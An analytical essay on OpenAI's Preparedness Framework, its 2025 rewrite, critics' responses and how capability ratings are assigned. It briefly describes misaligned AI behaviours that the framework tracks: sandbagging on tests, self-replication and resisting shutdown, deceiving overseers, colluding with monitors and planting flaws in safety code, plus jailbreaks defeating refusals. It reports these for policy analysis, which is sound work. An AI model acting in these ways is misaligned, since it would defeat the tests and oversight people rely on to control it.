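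Models rated High raised a similar worry. OpenAI defined deployment as release for "external impact", so the release rule did not seem to cover their use inside the company. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that a model rated High for autonomy could do novel machine-learning work on OpenAI's own code. He thought that if staff used it for that, there was a substantial chance it would speed up AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI improves itself. This seems to me a substantive gap in the rules, because an AI laboratory is the most likely place to use such a model.

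Wasil also asked which safeguards would be enough to lower a score. OpenAI had given no examples of sufficient ones, so in principle it could retrain a model against its own tests until the model passed. SaferAI warned that this would favour models that are good at passing tests and might leave a model just below the threshold in every category, which could be more dangerous than being slightly above it in one.

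These objections all concern whether OpenAI would apply the framework in good faith. Mowshowitz concluded that it relied on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". The main outside check OpenAI offered was audits of its scorecards by independent third parties. It also promised safety drills at least once a year and gave the board the power to reverse decisions. But the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board would decide when an audit took place, and OpenAI's example scenarios made audits conditional on finding qualified auditors. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) still described the framework as self-policed and untested, and warned that business interests could influence the ratings. When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he stood by essentially everything in his original critique.

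## What did OpenAI's 2025 rewrite change?

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. This version replaced the four risk levels with two capability thresholds, changed the list of categories, and stopped scoring models with safeguards applied. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI had published no successor by early December, so the 2025 text is still in force.

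OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025 mainly because it expected its models to soon become capable enough that safeguards would matter much more. Until then, it wrote, even its most advanced models had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It also wanted tests it could run more often, because it could now improve reasoning models without a long new training run each time.

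### Five criteria for tracking a risk

In 2023 OpenAI gave only a loose rationale for its list of categories. In 2025 it set five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a Tracked Category. The list below pairs each criterion with a risk that would struggle to meet it. Only the nuclear weapons example comes from OpenAI.

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. A general fear that AI will somehow end civilisation fails, because it has no steps that anyone could test or block.
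- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Help with nuclear weapons does badly here, since realistic tests would need classified information.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that leaked a hospital's patient records would do real damage but fall well short.
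- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with so little skill. Bulk spam fails, because criminals could already send it cheaply.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop or repair it. A gradual loss of office jobs would probably fail, because governments would have time to respond.

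Biological weapons meet all five criteria fairly easily. A model that can help a novice troubleshoot failed laboratory work creates a clear pathway to an outbreak, and OpenAI can test for that skill with questions about laboratory procedures. Novices had no such help in 2021. An outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody can undo the release of a contagious disease.

Cyberattacks already exist, so the "net new" test for cybersecurity depends on scale. OpenAI is concerned that automation could multiply existing attacks until defenders can no longer keep up. An attack on industrial systems could also cause immediate damage.

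AI self-improvement fits OpenAI's criteria less well. OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might be hard to track. In its account, faster research could produce new capabilities before the company can oversee them, leading to a loss of human control. That worry is reasonable, but the criteria require an identifiable route to severe harm, and OpenAI itself described the harmful consequences as hard to predict. OpenAI did not publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment of any category, so outsiders can't see how strictly it applied the criteria.

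Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach, arguing that a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail will fail against a system that knows more than its designers. He particularly regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI had listed as its own category in 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman was glad to see that category go. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

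Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend. A company that cannot measure a danger has reason to leave a wider margin of safety, not to watch the danger less closely. OpenAI would probably answer that a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can test for it. Mowshowitz suggested defining thresholds anyway, judging them qualitatively, and treating a suspected High capability as High.

### Why persuasion left and nuclear risk moved

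OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the category's risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not name the criterion they failed. The company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling where content comes from.

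Mowshowitz concluded that the fifth criterion was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. Propaganda usually works over weeks or months, and journalists, courts and rival campaigns can answer it. He replied that people might never repair this kind of harm, because the model would have persuaded them not to. He had in mind the old Critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and presumably could also convince them that it was harmless.

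The main difficulty with persuasion may have been measuring it. Goldman and Kahn, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), quoted an outside AI safety researcher who thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's own experience supports him, since the company learned little from its Reddit test of deep research about how close the model was to a "country-wide change agent".

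Others thought the removal was a mistake. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, since persuasion might be very dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that detects manipulated media, objected to "downgrading deception" as language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI had put its deception tests under persuasion in 2023. The framework no longer covers deception of the public, but it still covers a model's deception of its overseers, now in a Research Category.

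OpenAI's argument is good for ordinary political persuasion, where monitoring after release can catch a campaign while it is still small, but much weaker for the extreme abilities that the old High and Critical levels described. OpenAI kept nuclear weapons as a Research Category even though it could not fully study them, and it could easily have done the same for persuasion. Manipulation returned in May 2026 in the separate document OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

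OpenAI moved nuclear risk for practical reasons, without claiming that the danger was small. It noted that basic weapons designs are public, but the expertise for building a working bomb is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. The company therefore could not fully study the risk by itself and planned to consult US national security officials. Even Mowshowitz accepted this change, because he considered biology by far the largest of the four weapons risks in the old category.

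### The new thresholds

OpenAI now defines High as a capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means a capability that creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The table gives slightly simplified definitions for each Tracked Category. "Hardened" targets are well protected, and misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions the model takes by itself.

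| Category and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical: High | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | High-standard security controls; High-standard misuse safeguards before external deployment |
| Biological and chemical: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard; work on public policy and pandemic preparedness |
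| Cybersecurity: High | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High-standard security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment; work on cyberdefence policies and tools |
| Cybersecurity: Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
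| AI self-improvement: High | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls |
| AI self-improvement: Critical | Fully automates AI research, as shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a new model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

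The rewrite narrowed the biological thresholds in two places. A model can no longer reach High by helping an expert develop a weak new threat, which OpenAI had seen in 2023 as an early sign of worse to come. It can also no longer reach Critical by helping a complete beginner create a known threat. Mowshowitz still found the new definitions more sensible. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not say whether High meant enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, which would be 100 or a million potential attackers among a million people with basic training.

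In cybersecurity, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the definition of Critical. This addressed Mowshowitz's 2023 complaint about the word "all", although he called the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI used the new wording to rate a model Critical for the first time, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Stein-Perlman worried about the High threshold, which depends on automation, because he thought AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. The old Medium level had described that kind of help.

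The rewrite raised the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz considered all the abilities in the 2023 definition, such as a model stealing its own weights, well short of those of a superhuman researcher.

Mowshowitz also worked out what the second sign of a Critical model would mean in practice. OpenAI's example is a leap as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in just four weeks, and that pace must last "several months". If that means three months, the company would have produced about three new generations before it could confirm that the pace had lasted. Mowshowitz thought four generations were more likely, because the faster models would also help to build their successors. OpenAI labels this sign a lagging indicator and the superhuman researcher a leading one. The second sign is therefore presumably a backstop, since it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

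The baseline year also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI compares biological help with the tools of 2021, so a model does not look safer because last year's models were already helpful. For self-improvement, it uses a 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz thought that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to the High threshold when it published the rewrite.

Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that only cybersecurity clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. For a model rated High for self-improvement, the new framework requires only protection against theft and intrusion, so OpenAI could use the model throughout its own research without having to show that it was trustworthy. Akash Wasil had raised nearly the same scenario in criticizing the 2023 framework. The new text does cover important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, which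 Stein-Perlman welcomed.

OpenAI left the Critical safeguards for later and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had published no update by the time it rated Astra Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

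### The five Research Categories

OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The company commits to developing threat models and tests for them, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It has planned responses for these categories but has not set High or Critical thresholds for them.

| Research Category | The model's ability or tendency | Planned response |
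|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carries out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to realise a High threat such as a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performs differently in tests than in real conditions, which makes the tests unreliable | Use test methods that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability |
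| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires resources and commits crimes that together cause severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Works against its safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it or planting flaws in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a case for its safeguards that holds up against this behaviour |
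| Nuclear and Radiological | Meaningfully helps someone create a radiological threat, or enables or significantly speeds up undetected work on a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |

Two of these categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, came from the old "model autonomy" category, which OpenAI split into three. OpenAI tracked the third, self-improvement, but judged the threat models for the other two too immature to track them. Mowshowitz strongly disliked this. He cited RepliBench, a set of replication tests published the same week, as evidence that models were already close to copying themselves. He wanted OpenAI to track replication immediately and keep the 2023 wording as the definition of Critical until it had a better one.

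Mowshowitz was more alarmed by OpenAI's plan for models that undermine their safeguards. A model that is dangerous and actively works against its controls is misaligned, and he could not see why a company would consider releasing it with stronger controls. The plan is easier to defend for a mild tendency that shows up only under pressure in tests, but it does not distinguish that from persistent sabotage.

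OpenAI's planned response to long-range autonomy could close the gap in misalignment safeguards, because it applies to all three Tracked Categories, but Stein-Perlman could not tell whether it would. OpenAI calls such responses "potential" and does not say when it will test for abilities like this. Its promise to publish test results covers only the Tracked Categories.

### Why Low and Medium disappeared

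OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. Indeed, under the 2023 rules it could deploy a model rated Low or Medium, so a move between those levels did not change what the company had to do.

The levels did give outsiders information. Mowshowitz had used them as a scale, putting GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, and he was sorry to lose both the scale and the chart. The deep research scorecard, for example, recorded OpenAI's first Medium rating for cybersecurity. With only two thresholds, a model that had just become useful to hackers would get the same rating as one that could barely write code, and readers would have to find the difference in the detailed test results.

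The rewrite also changed the meaning of "High", which confused some of the coverage. In 2023, a High score could describe the risk that remained after safeguards. Since 2025, it has described what the model can do, regardless of safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously stopped at medium. But the old framework also let OpenAI release a model that had been High before safeguards, provided that the safeguards brought the score down. Mowshowitz, a critic of the rewrite, agreed that this was not a functional change. The rewrite did change how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

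### From a score to a judgement

The 2023 method was to rerun the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. Stein-Perlman explained that safeguards usually work when a tester just asks a dangerous question, but users can get round them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals. In the invented case of Alder-4, the safeguarded model would refuse the laboratory questions and score close to zero, but that score would not reveal the way around the safeguards that Alder's outside specialists found.

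OpenAI now prepares a Safeguards Report for a model that reaches a threshold. Staff first list the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, choose how to measure whether these work, and set how effective each must be. The report also covers the remaining risk and any limitations in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

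OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its examples of evidence include how much effort expert attackers need to find a jailbreak, how fast the company fixes a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

OpenAI can argue that it has guarded against harm from a misaligned model because the model cannot act alone, it reliably applies human values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems will stop harmful actions, or it has no access to the tools it would need. One such argument can be enough if it covers every plausible route to harm.

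This question is better than the old one because it concerns the protection people would face, not how a model answers a test. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently". Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI gave no level of assurance, so the same phrase could describe the standard for any danger. OpenAI promises an efficacy level for each safeguard, but it sets these levels itself for each deployment, and the framework contains no figures. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient overall. Readers cannot tell from the framework whether 91.5% is a good result.

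Some of the suggested evidence is also weak. OpenAI would count testers' failure to provoke harmful behaviour, or earlier models' good behaviour, in a model's favour. Stein-Perlman replied that a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. Similarly, a low rate of past jailbreaks is weak evidence that a new model would withstand a skilled team working on it for months. Mowshowitz doubted that layers of ordinary safeguards would hold for a model well above the High threshold, and expected them mainly to buy time.

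### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI also reserved the right to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Another developer might develop or release a model with High or Critical capability and protect it less well. OpenAI reasoned that this could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI itself did, and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. The company may then lower its requirements for that capability, but OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, and three further conditions apply:

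1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause drew some of the harshest comments in the press. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure rather than safety drove the company's decisions.

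The two specialist critics were kinder. Stein-Perlman called the section good because a promise to admit the change and share evidence is better than silence, though he did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rival. Mowshowitz accepted that a precaution can become pointless once the same danger is freely available elsewhere, but he wanted OpenAI to name the rival and say exactly what it was doing. He also noted that two companies could each accuse the other of recklessness, and proposed that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's protections included everything the rival's did and more.

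The first condition matters most, and it is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, and almost anyone can use it. One more such model may add little risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards, and a third company could make the same argument a month later. Each decision might look harmless even if their combined effect was not, because every extra model gives attackers another set of safeguards to probe. The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it sets no minimum level of safeguards, so OpenAI's could still be weak if another company's were weaker.

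A less noticed passage may matter more often. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgement about safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect comparable models. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence what counts as sufficient, even if OpenAI does not formally lower its requirements. OpenAI does not say it would have to acknowledge this publicly.

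### Does the text guarantee anything?

The rewrite also softened some of OpenAI's promises about checking its own work. The company put less priority on safety drills and more on continuous attempts to break its safeguards. In 2023 it had promised independent audits of its scorecards, but it now brings in outside testers only if it decides that a deployment warrants it and testing is available and feasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. The new text mentions fine-tuning in tests only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI listed the change to drills in its change log, but not the changes to audits or fine-tuning tests.

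Stein-Perlman claimed that OpenAI had ignored its earlier promises on audits and fine-tuning, and called the weaker wording on outside checks "more honest". Adler, too, was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document. In a subtitle on his own site, Stein-Perlman called the rewrite "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for misalignment.

Five months later, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) published the most systematic critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to study what an object makes possible for its user. Their version sorts these effects with six verbs: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. "Demand" and "refuse" are the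 strongest because nobody can work around them.

Coggins and colleagues first compared the framework's categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 groups. They then took clauses about three decision-makers (OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee) and assigned a verb to each clause. For example, they chose "allows" for the clause that lets the CEO reject the advisory group's recommendations, but only "requests" for the clause about the board stepping in to reverse a decision.

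They found that the framework requests evaluation in only three of the 24 risk groups, and only for some of the risks in those three. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities, because it removed the Medium level without adding any safeguards for it, and that it allows the CEO to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if competitors do. They concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation.

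The third finding is the strongest, and it matches Mowshowitz's reading that the decision is ultimately Sam Altman's. The other two are weaker. The 24 groups include environmental harm and unequal performance across social groups, which OpenAI never meant this framework to cover, and the authors acknowledge that the company tests for many other problems elsewhere. OpenAI could already deploy Medium models under the 2023 rules, so deleting the word gave it no new permission. The paper also treats Altman as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, which he had left a year earlier.

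The headline conclusion depends partly on the method. One of the authors' main reasons for saying the framework demands nothing is that it is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. The authors also find that the framework "refuses" to let the Safety Advisory Group block the leadership, but by the same reasoning a PDF file can't refuse anything either. They studied only this framework, so their result can't show whether OpenAI's text is weaker than its predecessor or other companies' policies.

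Their distinction between what a text requests and what it demands is still useful for reading the framework's wording. OpenAI states that a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, which is about as strong as a company's promise to itself can be. But the CEO appoints the people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, can overrule them, and approves changes to the framework. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI some credit for being open about this, which he thought much better than making commitments it didn't intend to keep.

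## How does a test result become a capability rating?

OpenAI staff test a model and compare its scores with levels chosen in advance. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. The scores strongly influence the rating but don't automatically determine it. OpenAI can also treat a model as High without proof that it has crossed the threshold, and has done so repeatedly since 2025.

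### From coverage to safeguards

OpenAI first decides whether its Preparedness Framework covers a release. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and can include an old model whose conditions of use change, for instance because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or publishes its weights. A smaller model derived from a model rated below High normally needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think the smaller model has become much more capable. The SAG decides unclear cases.

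Companies can also assess updates to models they have already released. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had first come out in July. It assessed the new versions, gave them the same ratings as the earlier ones and kept the same safeguards.

OpenAI runs every covered model through Scalable Evaluations, its name for automated tests that it can repeat for each release. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Setting the score beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. To bring out the model's full ability, testers use its strongest settings, the best supporting software available and, if necessary, a version that almost never refuses requests.

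OpenAI can check these results with slower and more expensive studies, which it calls Deep Dives. Outside experts may try to misuse the model, independent organisations may test it, or volunteers may use it while doing real laboratory work. The SAG can request any other study.

Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to read them, such as a flaw in a test. The SAG then has three options:

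- It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend safeguards and an assessment of them if these are not already in place.
- It can decide that the model has not crossed a threshold, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a Deep Dive because it needs more evidence.

OpenAI allows the SAG to choose the second option if the scores are below their indicative thresholds. It does not say what the SAG must do if a score is above its threshold but the members still doubt that the model is dangerous. The decision is a "holistic judgment", so the SAG can be either cautious or lenient.

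If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare the Safeguards Report, and the SAG judges whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones. It also starts this work before the formal rating if a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

The rating has visible effects for users. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login credentials. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking.

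### Why a test score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. The same model may do more after release if someone finds a better prompt or connects it to new software.

A model's test score can depend heavily on how it works through a task. GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model so far at capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI attributed this to compaction, a technique that helps the model keep working coherently through long tasks. Testers without compaction would presumably have recorded a lower score, and they could not have told from that score alone that the model was capable of more.

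A result just below an indicative threshold is therefore not very reassuring. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account and to reassess its tests as techniques improve. But its framework has no fixed safety margin, such as a rule that a score within ten points of the threshold counts as crossing it.

### Biology: a High rating without proof

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models could reach a High capability rating in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and treated it as the first model at that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for a High rating anyway.

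This became the normal treatment. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, that it was treating the model as High for biology "like other recent models".

More than a year after ChatGPT agent, the rating was still precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for Astra in some detail. OpenAI hypothesizes that would-be attackers mainly lack practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. It therefore used four laboratory troubleshooting tests to judge whether Astra had reached High.

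| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images, on problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 on serious errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
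| TroubleshootingBench | 156 on errors in procedures that are not available online | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' answers. For the tacit knowledge test, it took the experts' most common answer to each question and scored those answers as one set. For the other three tests, it used roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. The groups were small, with 36 virologists, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th percentile depends on two or three people's scores.

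The comparison is with experts even though High is about helping novices, presumably because a novice with a model that troubleshoots as well as a strong expert has something like that expert on call. But the novice must still describe the problem correctly and carry out the advice by hand, and none of the four tests measures whether novices can do this.

One of the four results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well below the threshold. It refused or only partly answered another 16 questions, and OpenAI counted all of these as correct, a deliberately generous assumption that raised the total to 54. If Astra had done as well on those 16 questions as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. If it had guessed at random on them, it would have scored 70%, below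 the threshold.

SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. A pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test with this method. The choice of method made no difference there, because the score was far above 31% with every method.

Three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High. It added that more uplift studies in real laboratories might eventually change that decision.

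A precautionary rating reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI can add safeguards without showing that a novice could make a weapon with the model, but it needs good evidence that a novice couldn't before it removes them. This is sensible when a mistake could kill thousands of people and the safeguards have comparatively minor drawbacks. In OpenAI's refusal tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 98.9% for Sol, which is a small drawback for legitimate biologists.

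The disadvantage is that outsiders now learn less from a "High" rating. OpenAI gives the same rating to a model that has demonstrably helped beginners and to one that it merely cannot rule out as able to help them. Readers have to check the test scores to tell which kind a model is.

OpenAI was more confident that Astra had not reached the Critical level for biology, which concerns new and highly dangerous threats. It used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus shell would package their contents. The correlation between its ranking and the laboratory results was 0.528, below the indicative threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done equally well. The thresholds are tentative. OpenAI said three of them were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

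### Cybersecurity: below High, then High seven weeks later

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.2-Codex that described the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future" and was already planning as though each new model could reach it. Its launch announcement reported three large jumps on one of its core hacking tests, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

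OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High, though it wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Sam Altman was less careful on X, where he called it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The system card is the better guide to what OpenAI had established.

The two decisions may reflect different standards of proof. In December OpenAI said that a model did not reach High, and in February it said it could not prove that the next model reached High. Both statements could be true of two models with very similar abilities. Given the earlier jumps, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably a better hacker than its predecessor, but we can't tell how much of the change in rating came from the model rather than from OpenAI's greater caution.

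By July, OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity, even Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In September it gave Astra a Critical rating.

### AI self-improvement: two ratings in eleven weeks

OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement on 3 September 2026. It used five tests:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
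- **KernelGen 1P:** write fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** reduce the time needed to train a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution reduces it by 72%.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improve an existing open-source model by training it further, with one chip and five hours.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** solve 72 problems from machine-learning competitions or similar sources.

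Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra also beat Sol at NanoGPT and did well at writing low-level code. OpenAI cautioned that improving a small training run does not show that a model could design and manage a full-scale one.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests used to assess High self-improvement in their own section, apart from "additional informational assessments". This change is useful because it lets readers see which tests were supposed to count towards the decision.

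OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model at this level, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the rating rather than dodging it, but he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with it to be enough when they mattered most.

The rating probably put little extra burden on OpenAI. For self-improvement, High requires only stronger security controls, which OpenAI already needed because of the model's ratings in biology and cybersecurity. The company therefore had less reason to resist the rating than if High had required it to restrict its own use of the model in research.

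### Can anyone measure a "mid-career research engineer"?

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect on a whole company is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The five tests instead measure how well the model does particular tasks.

The most direct measurement would be an experiment in which OpenAI gave some research teams the model and others a good human engineer, then compared how much they achieved. The results would still be hard to interpret. By late 2026 OpenAI's researchers had spent two years getting used to AI tools, so nobody could easily recreate the 2024 baseline. The results would also depend on what was holding each team back. A team waiting for computing power will not go much faster with a better assistant, human or AI.

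A model also differs from an engineer in ways that make "equivalent" hard to define. Astra failed on nine of the 41 bugs, and a patient engineer might have solved some of those. But an engineer cannot work on hundreds of bugs at once, all night. Which is the better assistant depends on whether a team needs to fix the hardest bugs or many ordinary ones.

OpenAI can measure parts of the engineer's job, and perhaps changes in the overall speed of its research, but it has to judge whether the results mean a model has reached the threshold. That is easy to judge for a model that can hardly write code or one that does most of the company's research, but difficult for a model near the threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both seem to have been near it, and reasonable reviewers could have disagreed about either.

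### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum, or to the best score the test can meaningfully record, that it no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one. OpenAI's tests have been saturating quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI assessed the hacking skills of GPT-5.2-Codex with capture-the-flag challenges, a benchmark called CVE-Bench and a simulated network called Cyber Range. By September 2026 it had retired the first two as saturated. OpenAI suspects that two of its four biology tests for High, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, have also reached or are approaching saturation.

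One of the newer tests, ExploitBench, is now saturated too. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. OpenAI had already used the test for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

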